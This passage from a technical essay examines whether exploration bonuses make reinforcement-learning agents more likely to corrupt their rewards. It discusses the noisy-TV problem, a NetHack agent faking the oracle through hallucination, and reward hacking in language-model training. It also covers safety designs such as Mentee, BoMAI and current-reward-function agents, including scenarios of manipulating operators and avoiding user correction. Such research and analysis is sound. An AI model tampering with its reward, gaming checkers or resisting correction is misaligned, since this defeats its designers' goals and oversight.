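Some bonuses can trap an agent even when the images are predictable. Suppose the screen shows a counter that goes up by one each time the agent presses a button. A predictor that has learned this pattern makes no errors, and the networks in an ensemble all make the same prediction. But each number is new to the agent, so a count bonus stays at its maximum. RND also gives a bonus until its second network generalizes to new numbers. The next table shows how each type of bonus should behave in principle, once the networks have had plenty of training.

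| What the agent can watch | Bonuses that stay high | Bonuses that fade |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns that change by themselves | prediction error in pixels or random features, RND, counts | prediction error in inverse-dynamics features, noise-corrected error, disagreement, learning progress |
| A few pictures that change at random when it presses a button | prediction error in all these features | RND, counts, noise-corrected error, disagreement, learning progress |
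| A new random picture at each press | prediction error in all these features, RND, counts | noise-corrected error, disagreement, learning progress |
| A counter that goes up at each press | RND, counts | prediction error, noise-corrected error, disagreement, learning progress |

A harder case is an endless supply of facts that are useless but can be learned, such as a television with a different page of an old telephone directory on every channel. Even an agent that measured information gain exactly would have reason to keep watching, because each page changes its beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it raises the reward that an ideal agent could expect. The telephone directory does not raise that reward at all, so they would not count watching it as valuable exploration.

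### Is a noisy television a delusion box?

Several of the experiments come close to building Ring and Orseau's delusion box, though this comparison is an interpretation. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' version of Super Mario Bros., one action replaces the next game frame with unrelated photographs. In Hou and colleagues' valley, one control freezes the car and feeds the agent random numbers. Both devices intervene between the world and the agent's senses, as the box does. They are like a delusion box with a single random program that the agent can run but not rewrite. Burda and colleagues' television is an ordinary object in the maze, but their warning would also fit the box. If the agent is itself the source of randomness, it "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

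A reward seeker uses the box to overwrite its reward. The television leaves the task reward correct, since the goal in the maze gives a reward of 1 whether or not the television is on. It raises the bonus instead, which the designers added as a measure of exploration. The agent computes the bonus exactly as they specified, and the bonus is high because the agent's prediction errors really are large. This makes the case more like the boat race, where the score worked properly, than like the short-circuited sensor in the shower. If we treat the bonus as a reward whose true value is the agent's learning progress, then lever N has an observed bonus of at least 0.9375 per pull and a true bonus close to zero.

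The two cases also call for different remedies. Once BayesExp has found lever T, removing its bonus changes nothing, because the task reward keeps it there. In the television case, the agent both finds the television and keeps watching it because of the bonus. If the designers repair or remove the bonus, the agent has no reason to keep watching, although it may need time to unlearn the habit.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

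Lidayan and colleagues call fixation on a noisy television a "counterproductive exploit". They define reward hacking as settling on behaviour that maximises the real reward and the bonus combined, but reduces the real reward. An agent that gives up the goal to watch television fits this definition.

Their explanation uses the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. It treats everything the agent has observed so far as part of its current state, so that learning something counts as moving to a new state. The value of being in situation s with history h is then the sum of two parts:

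V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of information, and the rest is the value of opportunity, which depends only on where the agent is. On this account, a prediction-error bonus is a rough signal for the value of information. It misleads the agent in front of a television because the error is high and the value of the information is zero.

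Their remedy extends a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number that expresses how desirable a state is, and the agent's bonus for moving from one state to the next is

γφ(new state) − φ(old state).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and φ is 10 in front of the television and 0 everywhere else. On arrival, the agent receives 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9. For every step it stays, it receives 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. If it stays forever, these losses add up to −9.9 after discounting, which exactly cancels the gain. If it leaves, it loses the rest of the gain at once. The bonus can therefore draw the agent to the television, but the agent gains nothing from it in the long run by watching.

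A potential that depends only on the agent's location can't reward the agent for what it has learned, so Lidayan and colleagues let the potential φ depend on the agent's whole history. They prove that a bonus of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best for a given prior over environments, and that no other form can guarantee this in every case.

Most agents search for a good policy in one environment, rather than for the best learning algorithm. For these agents, the proof requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. The bonuses over an episode of N steps add up to γ^N times the final potential, minus the initial potential. The initial potential is the same for every policy. Because the final potential has an upper limit, after some time it never rises by more than a tiny amount ε. From then on, a policy that maximises the real reward plus the bonuses is at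 most ε worse than the best policy for the real reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if one ends early, the agent must receive the remaining bonuses at its last step.

In one experiment, only one lever out of 100 gave a reward of 10. When the bonus was based on a potential that counted the different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than without a bonus and still learned to pull the correct one at every step. With a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the correct lever and others, and earned less real reward. In a second experiment, a car had to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. A bonus for its distance from the lowest point taught it to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal would have ended the bonuses. With a potential based on the greatest distance so far, it learned to reach the goal sooner than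 with no bonus.

The prediction error used in curiosity bonuses can go down as well as up, so it doesn't meet these conditions. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing it with two potentials. The first is the error of a fixed model at the agent's current location. This draws the agent towards unfamiliar places, but the bonus is later subtracted, as in the television example. The second is the best accuracy the agent's own predictor has achieved so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching static can't keep raising this accuracy, so the agent gains nothing by continuing to watch. The designers can replace the fixed model and the test cases between rounds of training, but not during an episode.

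This solution takes some manual work, and the test cases must include what the designers want the agent to learn. The agent can still waste time in front of the television early in training, because the guarantee concerns the policy it eventually settles on. The "real" reward in the theorem is whatever the environment delivers, so if lever T overwrites the register, the theorem preserves the policy of pulling T.

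## Does adding a curiosity bonus to a task reward make corruption more or less likely?

With the usual combined reward, r = e + β · i, the agent maximises its observed task reward e plus a weighted curiosity bonus β · i, without the separate exploration phases of BayesExp. A corrupting action affects both terms. The bonus favours trying it at first because it is unfamiliar, but if the agent keeps repeating it, the bonus comes to favour actions the agent has taken less often. The balance between these two effects depends on β, on how much more observed task reward the corrupting action yields, and on how many unfamiliar actions that don't corrupt the reward are available.

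### Six visits to honest work

Suppose T does overwrite the register, β is 1, and the agent counts its pulls of each lever. After N pulls of a lever, the next pull yields its observed reward plus 1/√(N + 1). Once the agent has pulled T many times, T yields 1 plus almost no bonus. W yields more only while its bonus exceeds 0.4, which requires N + 1 to be below 6.25. The agent therefore prefers W for six pulls, then prefers T because of its corrupted reward.

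The agent may have to pull T many times before it makes some of these visits, because T also has a bonus until it becomes familiar.

| Visit to W | Reward plus bonus from W | Pulls of T that pay more |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.600 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1.307 | 10 |
| 3rd | 1.177 | 31 |
| 4th | 1.100 | 99 |
| 5th | 1.047 | 448 |
| 6th | 1.008 | 14,698 |
| 7th | 0.978 | all |

An agent that doesn't yet know what T does expects a task reward of 0.1 from it, so the first pull is worth 1.1 with the bonus. If the agent always pulls the lever with the highest immediate total, and chooses W in a tie, it makes four of its six visits to W before trying T at step 5. It then observes a reward of 1 and stays with T until step 453, when it returns to W for one pull. Its last visit to W is at step 14,704. Without the bonus, the agent would never try T, because the 0.1 it expects from T is less than the 0.6 it expects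 from W.

A smaller bonus can be worse than a larger one. The agent first tries T when W's bonus has fallen below β − 0.5, and it later returns to W only if W's bonus is still above 0.4. Both conditions can hold only if β is above 0.9. If β is between 0.5 and 0.9, the bonus leads the agent to try T but is too small to ever bring it back to W.

The second effect is much larger when there is more honest work to explore. Suppose there are 1,000 levers like W and the agent already knows the reward from every lever. With the bonus, it would pull each of them five times before its 449th pull of T, so about 92 per cent of its first 5,448 steps would be honest work. Without the bonus, it would pull T at every step. Eventually the levers like W become familiar too, and the agent settles on T.

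### Planning, decay and resets

These calculations assume that the agent looks only one step ahead. Once the agent knows T's reward, looking further ahead wouldn't change the result. Each pull of a lever lowers the total from the next pull of that lever, so taking the larger total first is the best plan under any discounting. Before it knows T's reward, a patient agent may try T sooner because it values what it could learn. The assumption also matters if the levers are in different rooms, since the agent would then need a larger bonus to make the walk to W worthwhile.

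Designers often reduce β during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy away from the optimal one. But in the lever example, the optimal policy for the observed reward is to pull T forever, and only the bias from the bonus brings the agent back to W. If β had fallen to half its original value by step 453, W's bonus would be 0.22 and the agent would stay with T. Reducing β therefore removes the incentive to leave a corrupting action.

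A bonus that never fades can permanently draw the agent away from T, though not necessarily towards useful work. If the bonus is prediction error, the noise lever N keeps giving a bonus of at least 0.9375 per pull, as in the noisy-TV problem. With β above about 1.07, the agent prefers N to T, but its true reward is still zero. It would stay with honest work, W, only if W kept producing something new, with a bonus at least 0.4 higher than T's.

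Some bonuses reset at the start of every episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes these episodic bonuses from global ones, which compare a state with everything the agent has experienced. If the counts reset every 100 steps, an agent that knows both levers visits W at steps 3, 12 and 34 of each episode and pulls T at the other 97. The visits to W therefore continue indefinitely, but they remain rare unless episodes are short.

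### Agents that look for bugs

Video-game developers use exploration bonuses to find faults. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained 320 agents at Electronic Arts to explore a 500-by-500-metre map. The agents had no task reward. An agent received a reward of about 0.5 for reaching a point more than 5 metres from any point already visited. The reward for returning to a point fell steadily, reaching zero after 500 visits.

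The agents covered about 90 per cent of the map in 24 hours. They walked out through a wall where the researchers had removed the collision box, the invisible shape that makes a wall solid. They also found faults that nobody had planted. In one place, they got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the map. In another, they climbed a wall that players were meant to pass only by elevator.

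This is good evidence that novelty rewards help agents discover behaviour that designers didn't intend. It is weak evidence about whether agents would adopt that behaviour, because these agents had no task reward to corrupt and the bonus for any one place ran out. Gordillo and colleagues compared the curious agents only with agents that moved at random, which couldn't master the jumps and climbs needed to reach much of the map. Agents with a task reward might have found some of the same faults.

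*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier project by Bergdahl and colleagues in which agents with a user-specified reward found exploits. The survey also covers Wuji, a system that balances progress in the game with exploration and found three new bugs that developers confirmed. *CCPT* (2022) trains agents on curiosity and human demonstrations, and lets testers choose whether an agent concentrates on its target or on exploration.

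Agents that cover the whole map may still miss exploits that earn a high score. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) therefore searches the ice-hockey game NHL26 for varied ways to score goals with a high success rate. Its method is designed to make the agents' behaviour more diverse without lowering their performance. This goal is closer to a task reward with a bonus than map coverage is, and the exploits it targets are closer to those an agent would have reason to adopt.

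### A hallucinated oracle

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the dungeon game NetHack. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose between pairs of game messages, then trained a second model to turn these choices into a bonus. The language model tended to choose messages that suggest progress or exploration, such as "The door opens." The bonus for a message also shrank each time it appeared in the same episode, so the agent had a reason to seek variety.

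In one task, the agent received a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. With the task reward and the bonus combined, the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts, yet it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill the mold and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. The agent then approached another monster without attacking and waited until the hallucination made it look like the oracle. The agent received the reward because the game's check for success relied on this appearance.

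This action corrupts the reward, and it resembles what Ring and Orseau expected a goal seeker to do, which is to fake the observations that count as success. The agent with only the task reward didn't find it. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the bonus gave the agent new abilities that it could use to exploit the task reward. They call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward alone led to acceptable behaviour.

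The comparison supports the view that a bonus can make corruption more likely, but rewarding novelty alone was not enough. Agents made no meaningful progress on the task with random network distillation, either of two episodic novelty bonuses, or a version of the new bonus that gave every message the same value. The agent needed guidance towards survival and progress before it could reach such a complicated exploit.

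The same guidance could also lead the agent to complete the task as intended. When the researchers counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, it still did well, though it succeeded less often than before. With the original reward but a reworded prompt for the language model, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. The bonus made both solutions reachable, and small differences in the bonus determined which one the agent adopted. The study did not test whether an agent that had learned the exploit would keep using it after the bonus was removed.

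Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the hallucination among 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*. Because the anecdotes were chosen for surprising behaviour, they can show that such exploits occur, but not how much more often they occur with a bonus.

### Bonuses in language-model training

Researchers now use similar bonuses to train language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a task reward for correct final answers. Their bonus B is the average surprise of the words in the model's own response, so it rewards unusual solutions instead of unusual observations. The total reward is

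r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the task reward, ω is a weight that falls during training, α scales the bonus and κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward. Dai and colleagues added the limit because an unrestricted bonus might teach the model to write surprising but poor answers, which they describe as reward hacking.

Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 48.2 per cent without a bonus to 50.6 per cent when Dai and colleagues kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly. A bonus with a constant weight left accuracy at 48.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the bonus discourages the model from settling too early on solutions that earn reward for spurious reasons. They measured how varied the model's responses were and how well its confidence matched its accuracy, but they didn't count such solutions with and without the bonus.

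Their theory suggests that the bonus could make corruption either more or less likely. Among responses the checker accepts, training increases the probability of the more surprising ones by a larger proportion. If a rare response fools the checker, the bonus therefore reinforces it more than a common honest one. As the model repeats the trick, the response becomes less surprising and loses this advantage, but it still earns the task reward.

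The limit on the bonus can also protect a corrupted reward, because it stops the bonus from overriding the task reward whether or not that reward is accurate. If we apply the formula to the levers with ω = 1 and κ = 1.5 or more, the bonus can raise W's total to at most 1, so it can never make W more attractive than T, however familiar T becomes.

*A²TGPO* (2026) describes another method, Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), which rewards a model for gaining information as it searches for an answer. Each turn earns a reward for the change in the probability the model gives to the correct answer, and the final turn earns the ordinary outcome reward. Unlike a curiosity bonus, this requires the trainer to know the answer already. A page of random text earns nothing on average unless it moves the model towards that answer, but a mistake in the answer key would corrupt both parts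 of the reward.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a turn if the feedback changes what the model does next, compared with what it would have done without seeing the feedback. This doesn't require a known answer, but feedback that reveals a way to cheat could also change the model's behaviour and earn the reward. The paper reports task performance 14 to 16 per cent better than that of comparable methods, but this figure doesn't measure how the model achieved it.

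Two other comparisons with and without a bonus also did not measure whether agents exploited the task reward. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, found that agents performed significantly worse on shopping, household and computer-use tasks without the exploratory reward. They measured success and the amount of exploration. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. The agent without the bonus extended its abilities further, but a hardware conflict had stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps.

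Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured observed reward separately from true reward, which they call hidden reward. They trained language models in small text-based grids. In one, the model could take a forbidden shortcut without punishment whenever its supervisor was absent. When the prompt encouraged exploration, the model started using the shortcut later, but it still used it. A small entropy bonus, which rewards more random word choice, made no difference, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent.

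They attribute these failures to a lack of exploration, because the models found the exploit at once and never discovered the safe behaviour. But exploration helps only if the safe behaviour earns more observed reward. When no supervisor was present, the shortcut earned more than the safe route, so an agent that had tried both would still have reason to take the shortcut. In a boat race, the trained models moved back and forth over one tile for an observed reward of about 22. A different model that completed laps without any training received about 24. Switching to laps would have raised an agent's observed reward by only about 2, although its hidden reward would have risen from about 0 to 48.

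Exploration works better against an exploit that also keeps the agent from earning a higher reward. *SAGE* (2025) describes agents that were supposed to rewrite search queries but learned to copy them unchanged, which earned a fairly high score. The designers added a penalty for exact copies and a prompt that encouraged new versions. Copying was the familiar action, so pressure to try something else discouraged it. However, the designers already knew about the exploit, and they penalised only that behaviour.

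### Measuring discovery and adoption separately

None of these studies compares agents with and without a novelty bonus on both how soon they discover a corrupting action and how often they use it later. A suitable experiment would need an environment with a reachable corrupting action and a record of true reward that the agent can't see. Researchers would train many agents with the bonus and many without it, all for the same number of steps. They would record when each agent first tried the corrupting action, or that it never did. After the bonus had decayed to zero, they would measure the share of steps each agent spent on the action.

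This share would depend on both discovery and adoption, since an agent can't keep using an action it never found. A second pair of groups could start training with one forced use of the corrupting action, so that every agent had seen the reward it produces. Any difference between these two groups would be due mainly to the bonus's effect on adoption.

For the one-step agent with β = 1, the calculations predict that the bonus leads to more pulls of T in one part of the experiment and fewer in the other. If T works and the agents start without knowing this, the agent with the bonus first pulls T at step 5 and the agent without it never does. If both start with a forced pull of T, the agent without the bonus pulls it on all of the first 1,000 steps, while the agent with the bonus pulls it on 995. The experiment should also vary the number of honest levers, because 1,000 unfamiliar ones would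 make the difference after a forced pull much larger. Training would then have to last until the honest levers were familiar too, or the bonus might appear to prevent the agent from adopting T when it only delays this.

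## Can an agent explore without trying to corrupt its reward?

Most of the agents discussed so far do their own exploring and try to maximise the reward they observe. Some proposed designs have a person or another trusted agent explore instead, so that the agent's curiosity doesn't lead it to try actions that corrupt its reward. Others change how the agent uses its reward, so that it gains nothing from a corrupted one.

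### A mentor who explores

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, and then describe a safer agent called Mentee. When Mentee explores, it lets a mentor choose the action. At all other steps it maximises expected observed reward, as a plain Bayesian agent does. The mentor can be a person or an older agent and doesn't have to be good at the task. But the designers must be able to trust it not to cause the harm they fear, so they might choose a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

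Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about the mentor's policy, and it updates the latter only when the mentor acts. For every number m, it calculates the information G that it expects to gain about both by following the mentor for m steps. Each such stretch adds

1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G}

to the probability of deferring to the mentor at the current step, where η is a constant. As with Inq's expeditions, the stretches include those that could have started earlier. But Mentee's G is the gain from doing what the mentor would do, not from the most informative plan.

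Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. Both results require a bounded horizon and priors with finite entropy that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Deferral becomes rare because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, which is also why BayesExp's exploration becomes rare. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, so it would switch to that policy if its own earned less. Mentee may also earn more than the mentor, which an agent that only imitates can't do.

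They tested Mentee in the simulated maze where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling fell into traps. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the other three agents and its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of its steps. Deferring lost Mentee some reward, because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and Mentee's approximate planner was slow to bring it back.

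The comparison favours Mentee because only its mentor knew where the traps were. It shows that occasional help can replace dangerous exploration in this maze. The maze contained no reward-corrupting action, so the comparison doesn't test whether Mentee would take one.

### What the mentor can't prevent

In the three-lever example, suppose the mentor always pulls lever W. Mentee doesn't know this and thinks the mentor is equally likely to be one who always pulls W or one who always pulls the tampering lever T. By watching one pull, it would gain 1 bit about the mentor and, if the mentor pulled T, another 0.469 bits about the lever. The expected gain is 1.23 bits, and with η = 1 Mentee has a 57 per cent chance of deferring at the first step. If it defers and the mentor pulls W, the chance of deferring falls to 7 per cent at the next step and 2 per cent at the one after.

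Mentee still doesn't know what T does. It could find out only by pulling T itself, and this kind of information doesn't affect when it defers. BayesExp would pull T to find out.

Mentee may still pull T for reward. Like the plain Bayesian agent, it tries T at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9. Evidence from elsewhere can also lead it to try T. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying T becomes worthwhile once the probability that T tampers exceeds 0.13, and a slightly suspicious line in a manual could be enough to raise it that far from 0.1.

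If T works, Mentee then adopts it. Mentee's guarantee, like BayesExp's, concerns observed reward, so it doesn't prevent this. Curiosity therefore doesn't lead Mentee to discover corrupting actions, but Mentee can still discover them for other reasons and has the usual incentive to adopt them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that only its exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could lead it to destroy itself while maximising reward.

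Cohen, Catt and Hutter mention two approaches that also restrict the agent when it isn't exploring. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. Such an agent would never pull T if its mentor never did, but the method requires a finite number of fully observable states. In the other approach, the mentor blocks dangerous actions as they arise. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise the danger. But they expect that a mentor will often avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and would not recognise the danger if the agent tried it. For example, an engineer who has never heard of a bug in the reward register won't demonstrate it, but may not know which commands to block.

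### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a mentor with limits on what the agent can gain by corrupting its reward. Their agent, BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room. It prints text on a screen, and an operator in the room types replies and rewards. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and all remaining rewards in it are 0.

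Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to go outside and help it seize control of its reward. By the time the operator acted, the episode would be over and the rewards for it final. Power in the outside world would therefore come too late to be useful, however well the agent understood how to get it.

Before each episode, BoMAI decides whether to explore, with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1. In an exploratory episode, a mentor chooses every action. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability goes to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. As with Mentee, they assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's candidates and that the priors have finite entropy.

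BoMAI's safety result needs a further assumption, because the agent might not believe a correct description of the room. It might suppose that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell, rather than the number the operator types. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data. Under the memory-cell model, BoMAI could have reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell. Similarly, the agent in Michael Cohen's example can't tell whether its reward comes from the magic box or from the camera image.

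To make such models unlikely, BoMAI's prior penalises the memory a model uses during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's prior weight by a constant β below 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight, other things being equal. The "Space Requirements" assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can raise its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true environment. Cohen and colleagues argue this is plausible because such a model has to simulate the outside world as well as the room. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

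The evidence for this assumption is indirect. On a public leaderboard of learning programs, those that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a proof of concept, but it is weak evidence about models of a person in a room. They argue informally about how BoMAI would behave before it reaches the limit. They expect it to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

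BoMAI can still have an incentive to corrupt its reward from inside the room. If the operator judges answers by how convincing they are, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers even when they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply that this isn't dangerous in the same way as an attempt to gain power, so people can experiment with remedies. For example, after discovering an error, the operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, but argue that an operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing after leaving the room.

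If lever T were inside the room, BoMAI would initially be less likely than Mentee to try it. BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, in which T gives no reward, so it pulls W no matter how long the episode is. But if other evidence raised the probability that tampering works above one half, BoMAI would pull T, and would keep pulling it if the lever worked. The safety result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

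### Reward as evidence

Even after an agent discovers how to corrupt its reward, a design that makes corrupted reward worthless to it could keep it from doing so. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which gives each state's true value. For each state s, B(r | s) is the agent's probability of observing reward r, allowing for any tampering, and C(r | s) is its probability that r is the state's true value, according to its beliefs about u.

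Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself stop an agent from corrupting it. In one example, a chess program gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The program could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the program would become certain that it was supposed to lose. It expects a utility of 1 from this plan and 0 from a neutral position, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter show that such an agent always values actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

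They therefore add a rule. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. Losing with the sensor set to 1 breaks this rule, because the program is certain to observe a 1 but gives only a 1/3 chance to a loss being worth 1. Under the rule, the agent's expected beliefs about u after an action equal its present ones, and the value of the action becomes

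Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all states s and utility functions u.

The formula no longer includes the observed reward. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk is evidence that there is milk, but deciding to look shouldn't be. It would be if you planned to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes and count what you saw as evidence.

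A small simulation combined five situations with four sensor settings, in which the sensor worked normally, reversed the reward, was stuck at −3 or was stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The agent with the rule formed its beliefs about ten candidate utility functions from two states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate. Under most parameter settings, the rule then allowed it to choose only states with a working sensor.

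In the lever example, suppose the agent has learned from such trusted states that pulling T is worth 0, but still sees a 10 per cent chance of observing a 1 when it pulls T. B is then 0.1 and C is 0, so the rule forbids T from the start, which prevents both discovery and adoption. A curiosity bonus wouldn't change this, because the agent chooses only among permitted actions. But if the designers had derived C from the agent's forecasts for T itself, C would also be 0.1 and the rule would permit T.

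The main objection is that the designers must provide beliefs about utility that match the reward forecasts wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out these beliefs from a few trusted states, as in the simulation, but leave open how well this works when the match is only approximate. The rule as written requires exact equality, so a slight mismatch could forbid a harmless action. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, not an agent that explores over many steps.

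The rule can also permit some delusions. The chess program may jam its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, where the reward is 0 anyway. Everitt and Hutter reply that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which is unlikely without an incentive. They also expect the agent to prefer a sensor that keeps it better informed.

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes a more general problem, in which an agent that learns its reward function from people while also maximising it can manipulate their feedback. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent predicts which reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximises that function. It can't change that function by influencing people, but it may still have an incentive to learn more about it. Everitt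 and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to do so.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Another way to make tampering unattractive applies to agents that plan by simulating the future. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an early version called "model lookahead", which rewards the agent for the states it expects to reach instead of its present state. This could help prevent the agent from overwriting its reward function, because the function can penalise such a plan before the agent carries it out.

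Everitt and colleagues call their version current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to a 2007 proposal by Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent scores a future state S_t by R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_t stands for the reward function in force at step t. The new agent, planning at step k, uses R(S_t; Θ_k), the function in force now. If it considers rewriting its reward function to give the maximum for everything, it still scores the resulting states with its present function, so the rewrite does not raise their scores.

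The agent's reward function can now change from step to step, and designers can handle this in two ways. They can build an agent that plans for its later actions to follow a new reward function if the current one changes, or one that plans as if the current function will guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a grid where the designers want diamonds in a goal area. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on a tile to reverse how either rocks or diamonds are rewarded.

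| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | changes it to reward both | rocks and diamonds |
| Present function, anticipates changes | avoids the user and the tiles | rocks |
| Present function, ignores changes | neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles | diamonds, after the user's correction |

Neither of the new agents rewrites its reward function to get more reward, but the one that anticipates changes also stops its user from correcting a mistake. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let people update it.

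These results depend on assumptions about the reward function. It must score states of the world, not its own future settings. It must also be private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. For the agent that anticipates changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

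This design also does not prevent several kinds of corruption. If the current reward function rewards the wrong thing, as in the boat race, the agent will still exploit it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that the method is easiest to implement when the agent already knows its reward function. An agent that has to learn the function from observed rewards could learn from corrupted rewards as well as accurate ones.

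The agent might also tamper with the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, it can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the current reward function scores them as real. Everitt and colleagues address this with Hibbard's idea of rewarding the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. This can work in the grid because the agent can also remove the pictures, so it needs to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it would see without them. But the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs, and further training could change how the agent represents them. For example, the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean 90 per cent confidence in one state before the training and in another state afterwards.

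In the lever example, suppose the agent knows that its present function scores W as 0.6 and T as 0. It pulls W at every discount factor, even if it is certain that T tampers. If something else leads it to pull T and this overwrites only the register, the agent goes back to W because its function is intact. The design prevents adoption in this case. But if T rewrote the function to score T as 1, the agent would keep pulling T, because the rewritten function would become its present function.

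Everitt and colleagues leave incentives from intrinsic objectives, such as curiosity, to future work. A curiosity bonus could make the agent try lever T, which rewrites its reward function. With a bonus of 2 per bit of information, the first pull of T is worth 0.94, compared with 0.6 for W. The agent that ignores changes pulls T, and with probability 0.1 it permanently loses its original goal. The agent that anticipates changes also counts the expected loss of 0.06 at every later step, which totals 5.94 at a discount factor of 0.99, so it doesn't pull T. However, this agent also avoids its user in the grid of rocks and diamonds.
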